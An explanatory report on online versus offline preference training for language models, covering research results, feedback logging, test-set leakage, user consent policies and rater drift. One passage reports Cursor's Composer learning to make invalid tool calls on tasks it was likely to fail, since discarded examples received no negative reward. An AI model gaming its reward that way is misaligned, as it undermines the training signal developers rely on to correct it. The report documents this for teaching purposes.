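Many papers that report an advantage for "online" training collect no new human judgments. A careful example is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers relabelled four public datasets of comparisons with an 11-billion-parameter model and treated its preferences as the truth. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to pick the winner of each new pair the policy generated throughout training. Both methods used the same loss function, which is related to DPO.

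The online method reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was largest for summarising and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the offline method.

Both methods used the same original labels, so the result supports fresh sampling but, on its own, provides little evidence about fresh labelling. The new responses helped the policy make better use of what the preference model had learned from those labels.

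Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. To see whether the online method covered more kinds of response, they saved every pair it had produced, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. This hardly helped on most of the datasets, although the offline policy had seen exactly the same responses and verdicts in a different order. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the very latest version of the policy. An offline policy trained on pairs of better responses, from the finished online policies, improved only slightly on the starting model. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons of responses it is currently likely to write.

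The loss function helps explain this, because it rewards the policy for widening the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing responses. An offline policy can do that by making both less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls further. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses did become less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody compared. An online policy soon generates some of those responses, and the preference model evaluates them.

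Their results also give an indirect reason to collect new labels. The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, and the policy's true quality eventually fell. New judgments might fix an outdated preference model, which fresh sampling can't do, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

Later work suggests that the model generating the responses needs only occasional updates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO with such updates performed nearly as well as fully online training, which far outperformed offline DPO. The benefit of fresh responses may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that a model's own responses help mostly with questions that have a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended writing. Its experiments supported this. If this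 is generally true, fresh responses help most on tasks where people are least needed, because a program can often judge the responses.

### How many labels can a loop save?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that they needed far fewer labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, using up to 200,000 prompts. Instead of human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the probability that each would be preferred, then chose one at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes picked the worse response, as people do.

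They compared four methods:

| Method | When the policy writing the responses changes | Which pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Never | Two random responses |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Online with exploration | After every 64 choices | The most informative pair out of 16 responses |

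The exploring method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the one-off method with 200,000. The one-off method also generated new responses while training its policy and scored them with its reward model, so the difference can't come from the fresh sampling that Tang and colleagues studied. Fresh labelling is a much more likely cause.

To find informative pairs of responses, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts which response would win. The method picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

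The researchers tuned all four methods, but they don't say how much of the tenfold saving came from collecting labels as the policy changed and how much came from other improvements. The one-off policy learned from random pairs of its responses, while the online policies also learned from the best and worst of 16 responses. Online training also tended to collapse after a while, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive number to the training signal for every response. Before this addition, the signal was the response's predicted chance of beating the alternative, minus one half.

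The periodic method is the fairest comparison with one-off labelling. It retrained both models from their original starting points on all the choices so far, much as Anthropic had done, and otherwise worked like the one-off method. It did better than one-off labelling, though Asghari and colleagues show this only as a curve. The exploring method needed fewer than 25,600 choices to show its tenfold saving. The periodic method's policy first changed after 25,600 choices, so rounds of that size can't produce the same saving by then.

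Updating after every 64 choices means more than 300 updates in the first 20,000 choices. That would take 65 days at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, or six years at one a week. A simulated judge answers instantly, but *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the wait for human labels often makes it infeasible to update after every judgment.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected once, a thousandfold reduction. They got this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. For the one-off method, the curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as they used. The thousandfold reduction is therefore a guess, whereas they did measure the tenfold reduction, at least with a simulated judge.

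Choosing informative pairs doesn't always help. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges. Active selection did no better and made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. When they trained the small Gemma-2B model to be harmless using one of the judges, its average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 points with random selection, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with active selection.

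The two teams chose pairs in nearly opposite ways, which may explain the conflict. Asghari and colleagues picked pairs on which their 100 networks disagreed. Oh and colleagues first picked prompts where the policy's output was uncertain, then pairs whose scores, calculated from the policy's own probabilities, were furthest apart. A large gap can mean that the policy already rates one response as clearly better, so the label may add little. Oh and colleagues tested only this method of active selection.

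Developers can also choose informative pairs without repeatedly collecting new responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* used comparisons that Anthropic had already published. An algorithm chose which labels to reveal next, in batches of 50. The resulting reward models predicted preferences more accurately than those trained with other selection methods. The labelling still has to be done in stages, but the responses can all come from one old model. A fixed set of responses may therefore provide some of the saving that people attribute to continuous feedback.

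### Meta's recent prompts and its run of releases

*CharacterFlywheel* is the main source for results with real users. Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

Training on recent prompts raised depth of engagement by 10.6% but breadth by only 1.6%, so it mostly increased engagement among people already using the characters. Only the prompts differed, so this is good evidence for refreshing prompts, which a company can do from its logs without paying for new labels.

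Meta's series of releases is closer to a test of the whole loop. After the public launch, Meta released eight new versions and compared each with the one already in use, usually giving each version to 10% of users for a week. Seven of the eight raised both breadth and depth, though not every gain was statistically significant. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12, the exception, left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%.

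This is an impressive record, but it can't show that new labels caused the gains. Suppose Meta had stopped collecting judgments at launch and carried on with all its other work. Its engineers would still have let characters make images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and switched to a better reinforcement learning method, which raised it by 1.5% in a separate test. They would also still have tested candidates and held back the bad ones. A series of releases from that imaginary team might have been nearly as successful or much less so, and Meta's results don't say which. (Airbnb did compare two sets of labels, but they differed in much more than timing.)

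### When one batch is the better choice

Collecting labels in repeated rounds takes more computing and staff time than labelling once, even if the total number of labels is the same. Suppose the shop has a budget for 4,000 comparisons. If it collects them in four batches of 1,000 and pools the data each time, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, its reward models have to process 1,000, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, for a total of 10,000 instead of 4,000. The shop also has to train and test four policies and have staff available four times. More frequent rounds quickly add to this work, and Asghari and colleagues describe this kind of repeated retraining as computationally onerous. If one batch gives the shop a good enough assistant, the extra rounds are hard to justify.

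Fixed data are also better for research. The Interactive Agents Team notes that researchers can collect a fixed set of labels once and use it to compare many model designs and training methods. The team calls judgments of one particular policy "expensive, dynamic, and *local*" because they are most useful for policies that behave similarly. Even the research on online training depends on fixed datasets. Tang and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* all used comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022 and published. Their experiments would have been harder to repeat or check if each had needed its own raters.

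A fixed dataset is also easier to audit. An auditor can read it before training starts and know that it contains every human judgment the model will learn from. In a loop, the judgments in round one affect which responses people see in round two. If a careless rater approved some wrong refund periods in the first round, deleting those labels later doesn't remove their influence, because the shop has already trained a policy on them and collected comparisons of that policy's answers.

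On tasks with automatic checks, a developer can get feedback on every version of a model without collecting new human labels. But *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training only on these tasks brought little benefit to open-ended ones and sometimes made models worse at them. Models improved significantly when they trained on one kind of task and then on the other.

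Finally, a loop that relies on the current model's responses can't teach the model to do things it almost never does. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of online preference training. If the shop's assistant never offers to replace a broken wedding present, the staff can't mark that answer as the better one. A fixed dataset can include it, because its answers can come from support staff or a more capable model.

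*Is On-Policy data always the Best Choice* shows how much the starting model matters. The researchers trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds, using either fixed pairs that other models had written or new pairs from the model itself. The same AI judge labelled everything. The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

| Training data | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
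|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed pairs | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Its own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed pairs, then more fixed pairs | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed pairs, then its own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, which had already had a lot of training, gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from the fixed pairs. Its best score, 44.5%, came after two rounds on its own responses. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the fixed pairs. But after a round on the fixed pairs, its own responses raised its score by 12.5 points, while more fixed pairs added only 3. Phi-2 was weak enough that its own responses made it worse, both in the first round and after a round on fixed pairs. For a model like Zephyr, the best plan is to label a varied fixed dataset first and start repeated collection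 once the model's own responses are good enough to be worth comparing.

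## What systems and records does a loop need?

By its tenth round, the online shop has ten versions of its assistant, ten batches of judgments, and some customers who have withdrawn permission to use their chats. To keep the loop working, its engineers must be able to trace which version wrote an answer, who judged it and under what instructions, and which later versions were trained on it.

### One answer's path through the system

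Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive, and version 7 of the model answers three days when the shop takes ten. The server has to save the model's full input, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any refund rules the system looked up. It also has to save the answer, the time, the model version and settings such as the temperature. Without the version, the shop can't tell on-policy answers from old ones or trace the mistake to the right model. Each answer needs its own version label because a new version may go live mid-conversation.

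Reinforcement learning on real use also needs the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Recalculating these probabilities later from the saved version sometimes gives very different values, as Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Computers round as they add, so a total depends on the order of the additions, and the software that serves a model may use a different order from the software that trains it. The problem is worse in a model like Composer 2, which sends each token through only a few of its many "experts" (separate blocks of parameters). Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks, also on the podcast, gives the example of 8 out of 384. A tiny rounding difference can change which expert ranks eighth, and training then adjusts an expert that played no part in the answer. To prevent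 this, the two companies log which experts the server used and make the training software use the same ones.

The log must include answers that failed outright. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

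If an assistant has several components, the log also needs to show what each one did. For every response, Shukla and colleagues at NVIDIA recorded the question, any rephrasing of it, the component that handled it, the documents retrieved, the prompts, the time taken and the results of safety checks. Thumbs ratings and comments went into a separate database, and a pipeline joined these to the logs. Users see only the final answer, and their comments sometimes blamed the wrong thing. A thumbs-down alone would not have revealed, for example, that the assistant had expanded "RESS planning team" in a question to "Resource Planning team", when RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services. Their published list of fields doesn't include the model version, which a loop with frequent releases needs.

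Next, the shop samples some conversations for people to judge and removes personal data from them. Meta uses fixed rules and models to remove personal data from chats with its AI characters before raters or training software receive the text. The shop should save the version of its privacy filter with each record, so that when it finds a gap in the filter, it knows which records to clean again. However, removing names doesn't remove everything private. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat can reveal that someone has HIV and how they caught it. It also cites reporters' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and said they routinely had access to identifying information.

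A staff member then compares two answers to the refund question. The shop must store both answers in the order shown, along with the choice, the rater, the date and the version of the guidelines. It needs these records to investigate disagreements between raters and changes in their standards. Dates are especially important for numerical ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing policy's outputs, so a 7 from the first week might not mean the same as a 7 from the last.

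The team should also keep the original judgment or action, not just the reward it calculated. Suppose Cursor raises Tab's threshold for showing a suggestion from 25% to 30%. It can recalculate the reward for every logged acceptance as 0.7 instead of 0.75, and for every rejection as −0.3 instead of −0.25. If it had saved only a final reward that also depended on the suggestion's size, it might not be able to tell how much of that reward came from the user's action and how much from the size.

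When the round closes, the shop saves the judgments as a dated batch and doesn't edit it afterwards. Any corrections go into a new version of the batch, because overwriting the old one would make it impossible to reproduce the training run. For each run, the shop records the batches used, the starting checkpoint, the code version and all the settings. It also logs which customers received the new model and when, and keeps the old model ready to restore, so that it can connect a sudden rise in complaints to a release and quickly undo that release.

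One complete feedback record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Response ID | R-48213 | To match the answer with later reactions |
| Time served | 3 March, 10:42 | To find the rules and release in force |
| Version and settings | Version 7, temperature 0.7 | To tell whether the data are on-policy |
| Full input | Instructions, conversation, refund rules | To judge the answer in context |
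| Output | The answer, token probabilities, all tool calls | To train on it and trace errors |
| Sampling | Chosen at random, 1 chance in 200 | To estimate how common the problem is |
| Permission | Training allowed, January terms | To exclude chats it may not use |
| Privacy filter | Filter 3, name and order number removed | To clean the record again if the filter had a gap |
| Options shown | Answer A on the left, B on the right | To check for a bias towards one side |
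| Judgment | B is better, because A gives the wrong date | To train the reward model |
| Rater and guidelines | Rater 12, guidelines 4, 5 March | To investigate disagreements |
| Later outcome | Refund arrived after ten days | To correct a misleading thumbs-up |
| Use | March batch, training only | To keep it out of tests and to delete it if asked |

### Choosing which conversations to judge

A random sample of the shop's traffic would be full of near-identical questions about parcels. The shop could avoid this by removing near-duplicates, as Meta does. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how a model with a billion parameters turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. Meta then drops prompts that are too close to one another. If a van breaks down and 400 customers ask where their parcels are, raters might see only a handful of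 these questions. The shop should still record the full count so that it knows this was the day's most common problem.

Meta's other two main rules change the mix by requiring that at least 10% of each batch be first turns and that no character account for more than 3%. The cap means any batch must cover at least 34 characters, however popular the top few are. Meta also monitors the sample's mix of regions, languages, conversation lengths, user goals and prompt difficulty, and adjusts it towards either the real mix or a chosen target.

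These rules help with training but distort averages. Suppose one character has 20% of real conversations, and users like 60% of its replies but 80% of everyone else's. The true average is 76%. In a sample that holds the popular character to 3%, it comes out at 79.4%. The developer can undo this by giving each conversation the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{share of real traffic}}{\text{share of the sample}}$$

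Each of the popular character's conversations then counts about 6.7 times (20/3), and each of the rest about 0.82 times (80/97), which brings the average back to 76%. This works only if the developer stored the real shares or each conversation's chance of selection. Weighting also can't recover groups that the rules excluded altogether, and a few conversations with very large weights make an average unreliable.

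### Keeping test conversations apart

Meta draws its training and offline test prompts from the same kind of traffic but keeps the conversations completely separate. Otherwise a new version could score well because it had learned the test answers, and its score would be a poor guide to how it will handle new customers. The same applies to a reward model that helps choose between versions.

Test data can leak into training in more ways in a loop than in a single round. One chat can produce several examples, and the prompt for a customer's fourth message contains the first three. If the shop splits its data by message, parts of the same chat end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by customer and making the assignment permanent is safer. If the shop instead pools its data and picks a new random 10% for testing each round, then after three more rounds a conversation from the first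 test set has a 99.9% chance of having been in the training data at least once ($1 - 0.1^3$). If each model version is trained from the previous one, the first test set is then nearly useless. Near-duplicates can leak too, so the shop also has to check for them between the two sets.

Test sets need refreshing because traffic changes. Meta's September 2024 reward model still looked accurate on comparisons from that month long after its accuracy on newer ones had fallen to little better than guessing. So Meta periodically updates the prompts in its offline tests. But a test that changes completely every month can't show progress. If version 7 scores 80% in March and version 8 scores 78% on new questions in April, the assistant may have got worse or the questions may have got harder.

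The solution is to keep a fixed core alongside the new questions. Meta's comparison of four reward models on four dated batches can serve as a model for this. Each column holds the comparisons fixed, so changes down it come from the reward model, while changes along a row come from the data. Meta also scored all four models on the pooled comparisons:

| Reward model trained on data up to | Static comparisons | Live chats |
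|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.0% | 63.2% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.6% | 65.0% |

The test is the same for every model, so the rise is a real improvement on that mixture. The test still favours the later models, which had trained on batches that the earlier ones had not, and it doesn't predict how the December model would do in January.

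The shop could keep 500 questions fixed, add 500 new ones each month, and score each half separately. It should also run the previous version on the new questions, which is another reason to keep old checkpoints. If refunds speed up from ten days to three, the shop must correct the expected answers in the fixed half and rescore the old versions. If it uses the same 500 questions to choose between dozens of candidates, it will eventually favour versions that happen to suit those questions, so it also needs a reserve set that it uses only occasionally.

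### How long does a round take?

The table gives two illustrative time budgets. One is for a weekly cycle in which five of the shop's staff each make 80 comparisons a day. The other is for a coding assistant on a five-hour cycle like Composer's.

| Step | Weekly cycle | Five-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Gather answers | Monday morning, to sample and clean 1,000 pairs | 2 hours 30 minutes of normal use |
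| Wait for judgments | Monday afternoon to Wednesday evening | 1 hour for the last users to react |
| Check them and calculate rewards | Thursday morning | 20 minutes |
| Train | Thursday midday to Friday midday | 15 minutes |
| Test | Friday afternoon | 50 minutes |
| Release | Monday morning | 5 minutes |

Cursor has published only some of the figures for its cycle. When Cursor first trained Composer 2 on simulated tasks, a training step took 5 to 15 minutes. An update from live use may take longer because it needs a very large batch. Sending the new weights to servers elsewhere in the world usually took less than a minute, and the servers paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. The full model is a terabyte, but few weights change in each step, so the companies send only the changes, which can be 20 times smaller.

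Faster training would hardly shorten either cycle. In the five-hour cycle, halving the 15 minutes of training would save 2.5% of the time, while halving the time spent gathering answers would save 25%. In the weekly cycle, the human work takes the longest. If the five staff judged cases during normal work at the pace of Airbnb's support staff, about 11 a day each, the 1,000 comparisons would take 18 working days and the weekly cycle would become monthly.

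A developer can release more often by overlapping the steps, so that staff judge one batch while the computers train on the previous one. If step $i$ takes time $t_i$, then

$$\text{time between releases} = \max_i t_i, \qquad \text{delay from answer to release} = \sum_i t_i$$

The shop could then release about twice a week, because the slowest step, judging, takes 2.5 working days. But the judgments would still take a full working week to reach a new version, so each version would learn from answers written by a model two releases old.

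Cursor overlaps the steps in its simulated training but not in its training on live use, where it wants fully on-policy data. Cassano says this leaves the processors idle for long periods. Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle for stability while it worked out the best training settings, but longer tasks will eventually force it to lengthen the cycle. If users had to wait three hours for an agent to finish before they could react, the five-hour cycle in the table would take eight hours.

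Some feedback arrives too slowly for either cycle. Meta's A/B tests collect data for a week, and a five-hour loop could release 33 versions in that time. A weekly loop that waited for such a test before each release would take twice as long. Developers therefore have to test some versions more briefly than others, or let the long tests run alongside later rounds. Similarly, the shop learns whether a promised refund date was right only after ten days, so its system must be able to add that outcome to an old record and use it in a later round. If the system instead treats "no complaint yet" as approval when the weekly batch closes, the loop will reward answers whose faults take longest to appear.

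### The night the sign flipped

In 2019, a training loop run by Ziegler and colleagues went badly wrong while unattended. They were training a model to continue passages of fiction in a happy tone, with raters judging its latest outputs throughout the run. Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

A bug like this would normally produce gibberish. Reversing the whole reward, including the KL penalty, would also reward the policy for moving away from the starting model's text:

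$$-(r - \beta\,\text{KL}) = -r + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which cancelled out that part of the error. Training therefore maximised $-r - \beta\,\text{KL}$, which pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text that was still fluent English.

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished.

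More or better feedback would not have helped. More accurate ratings would have made the reward model better at identifying the worst text, which the flipped sign then trained the language model to produce. Raters were asked to pick the best of four continuations, so they could not report that all four were unacceptable. The software could already pause training when the supply of labels fell behind, but it had no way to pause when raters were horrified by the outputs.

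Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production when they see a fault. For the shop, this could be a button beside the two answers that pauses training, blocks the next release and alerts an engineer. Pausing should be easy, but an engineer should decide when to restart. A false alarm delays training by a few hours, whereas a rater who has to email a manager may give up, or the manager may be asleep. Raters also need to know that they won't lose pay for pressing the button.

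Some alarms should be automatic. Before each training run, the shop could put a few obviously good and bad answers through the complete reward calculation and start only if the good ones score higher. This test takes seconds and would probably have caught the 2019 bug. During training, the shop can watch for sudden changes in refusals, answer length or safety warnings. It can also have people compare a few new outputs with the starting model's. If people usually prefer the starting model while the training score keeps rising, something is wrong. Cursor caught one problem of this kind by monitoring how often Composer edited code and seeing that the rate had begun to fall sharply.

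A loop that learns only from users has no raters to press a stop button, so the checks before release must stop a bad version automatically when nobody is watching. In a nine-hour night, a five-hour loop can finish one version and most of the next.

### Permission to train on what users write

Paid raters produce judgments for training, but people who ask a chatbot for help may not realise that developers can train on what they write. Before a rule change in 2025, Anthropic used Claude conversations for training only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to choose whether to allow this if they wanted to keep using Claude.

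Anthropic keeps users' new and resumed chats for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. The five-year period also applies to feedback that users submit about Claude's responses. Anthropic presented the new terms as giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described them as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because they allow training unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default matters because many people never change a setting.

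Consumer AI products now typically train on users' data unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat. GitHub adopted a similar default for individual Copilot plans on 24 April 2026. It may use suggestions that users accept or modify, the surrounding code, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. These are most of the data a feedback loop needs. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (September 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as using chats for training by default, and reported that Meta's rules vary by country.

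Companies usually don't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial services, OpenAI doesn't train on business data unless the customer opts in, and GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise plans. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default and consumers have to opt out, where they can. As a result, a model trained on user feedback learns mainly from consumers who haven't opted out, and their requests may differ from those of a hospital or a bank.

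King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't address this, so they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

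The policies were especially unclear about user feedback. Only Anthropic and Google explicitly listed it as a source of training data, and the other four companies did not specify whether they used it. A user who pressed thumbs-down therefore could not tell from most of the policies whether that rating would help train a model. The study examined the companies' written policies rather than their practices, and some of the policies have changed since.

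Under these rules, the system has to store the permission that applied to each conversation at the time, because a single yes or no on the customer's account isn't enough. At OpenAI, opting out stops training only on new conversations. If a customer of a company with similar terms opts out in June, the company may still use a chat from March but not one from July. The system also has to check again before each training run, because the customer may have since deleted the March chat.

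Keeping data for years also increases the chance that it will leak. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reports that links to 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users ended up on public sites without OpenAI's knowledge. Yet removing every link between a chat and its author can make deletion harder. Google, for instance, disconnects human-reviewed chats from the user's account and by default keeps them for three years. The shop could keep the link in a separate, restricted table, so that raters can't see who wrote a chat but the shop can still find and delete it when the customer asks.

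Deleting a chat from the database doesn't remove it from a model. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but this doesn't change existing models. King and colleagues note that a company may keep benefiting from deleted data through models already trained on it. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered three companies that misused personal data to delete the data and the algorithms they built with it, but by the time of their study it had not done this to a large developer of language models.

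The effect of deleting a chat depends on which model each new version starts from. A developer that starts each version from the original model, as Anthropic and Meta did, can drop the chat from the next round's data, though some indirect influence remains, as it does after deleting a careless rater's labels. If each version continues from the last, the chat's influence stays in the weights. To be sure of removing it, the developer would have to return to the checkpoint from before the chat entered training and redo all the training since. If the loop updates the model every five hours, a deletion request that arrives after 30 days would mean redoing about 144 updates.

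## How are human judgments kept consistent over months?

In March, the online shop's staff give version 7's answers an average of 6.8 out of 10. In April, they give version 8's answers 7.3. Either the assistant has improved or the staff have become more generous. The shop can't tell which from its records of who gave each score and under which guidelines, so it has to test its raters as well as its model.

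### Re-rating a fixed set of old answers

The shop can test its raters by having them score some old answers again. In March, it sets aside 200 answers they have just scored. In April, it mixes these with version 8's answers without telling the raters which are which.

| Average score | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of old answers | 6.4 | 6.7 | +0.3 |
| Newest version's answers | 6.8 | 7.3 | +0.5 |

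The old answers have not changed, so the 0.3-point rise in their scores must come from the staff rating more generously. If the staff were equally generous to version 8, only 0.2 points of its 0.5-point gain are real. If the old answers' scores had fallen by 0.3 points instead, the real gain would have been 0.8 points.

US school testing has long used this method. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), raters marking a new year's written answers also re-score some from earlier years. According to NCES's *t statistics*, supervisors then divide the average change in score by its standard error. If the result falls outside the range −1.5 to 1.5, marking stops until the trainer and supervisor have a plan, which usually means discussing example answers with the raters or retraining them. If the shop's re-scores differ from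 the originals with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.11, and the result is about 2.8, so the shop's staff would have to stop under the NCES rule. With many answers, the rule raises a false alarm about 15% of the time. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that the usual statistics for re-scored papers assume the wrong sampling model, so the cut-off is better used as an alarm than as an exact test.

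Unless raters re-score a fixed set of items, a developer can mistake drift in their judgments for progress. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a human. The team tuned an AI evaluator to these ratings and used it to choose six new ideas for a second session, typically about three weeks later. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10 than the first six. But the human-written idea, which the researchers rated again without being told it was a repeat, rose by 0.44. After subtracting each person's drift, the change in the AI ideas' scores was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

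The tuning may have helped a little, or not at all. Even the rise in the human-written idea's score wasn't statistically significant, because each person re-rated only one idea and individual ratings were very noisy. One person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the person had changed their mind. A fixed set therefore needs many items to be very useful.

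Raters can also change a score because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users re-rated 71 of their own AI conversations about 44 hours later, and their trust in the answers fell. Trust was the only rating that changed statistically significantly (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence when a study tests several ratings. Interviews suggested that some users had since seen how the advice turned out. If the shop's staff lower their score for a refund answer after hearing the customer's complaint, the change reflects better information rather than a stricter standard.

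### Scores drift more than comparisons

The largest study of drift, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

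Yet in 2024, when most of the voting took place, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Their ranking of the models held steady while their standard for an acceptable answer rose. Similarly, the weight the Duke researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

Rising standards can also hide progress. Models improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that a typical one from the end of the period would have scored about 78% against one from the start. Yet across the whole site, voters called both answers bad about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of the time) as in May 2023 (19.4%).

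The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so hiring new raters would not have solved the problem. But the drift was so similar across models that Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some pairs and subtract it from others. This correction reduced the average rise for 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

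These voters were volunteers without guidelines, and they wrote new prompts each time, so the answers varied even though the models stayed the same. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the trend. Paid raters with detailed instructions may drift less, or in another direction. The Duke researchers became more generous, if anything, so a developer can't simply apply a correction from another study.

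Preference training relies mainly on comparisons, which gives it some protection against changes in raters' standards. The risk is greater for labels such as "acceptable", "unsafe" or "I would use this reply", and Chen and colleagues warn that pooling them from different periods mixes different standards. For comparisons, the shop can ask staff to judge old pairs again and count how many choices they reverse.

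### Measuring agreement

Raters can also differ from one another within a single round. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two members of staff check the same 100 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 10 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers. But A accepts 90% and B accepts 85%, so even if neither had read the answers they would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

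$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this case, $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.32$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters had instead compared pairs of answers and each chosen the left-hand one half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Agreement figures that aren't corrected for chance, such as Airbnb's, are therefore hard to compare across different questions.

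NCES expects a kappa above 0.7 for school questions marked on a two- or three-point scale and above 0.6 for those marked on a four- to six-point scale. It also expects agreement with an earlier year's scores to come within 8 to 10% of the agreement among that year's raters. This second standard is sensible for the shop too, because if its staff agreed with one another on only 70% of pairs in March, April's staff shouldn't be expected to match 90% of March's choices.

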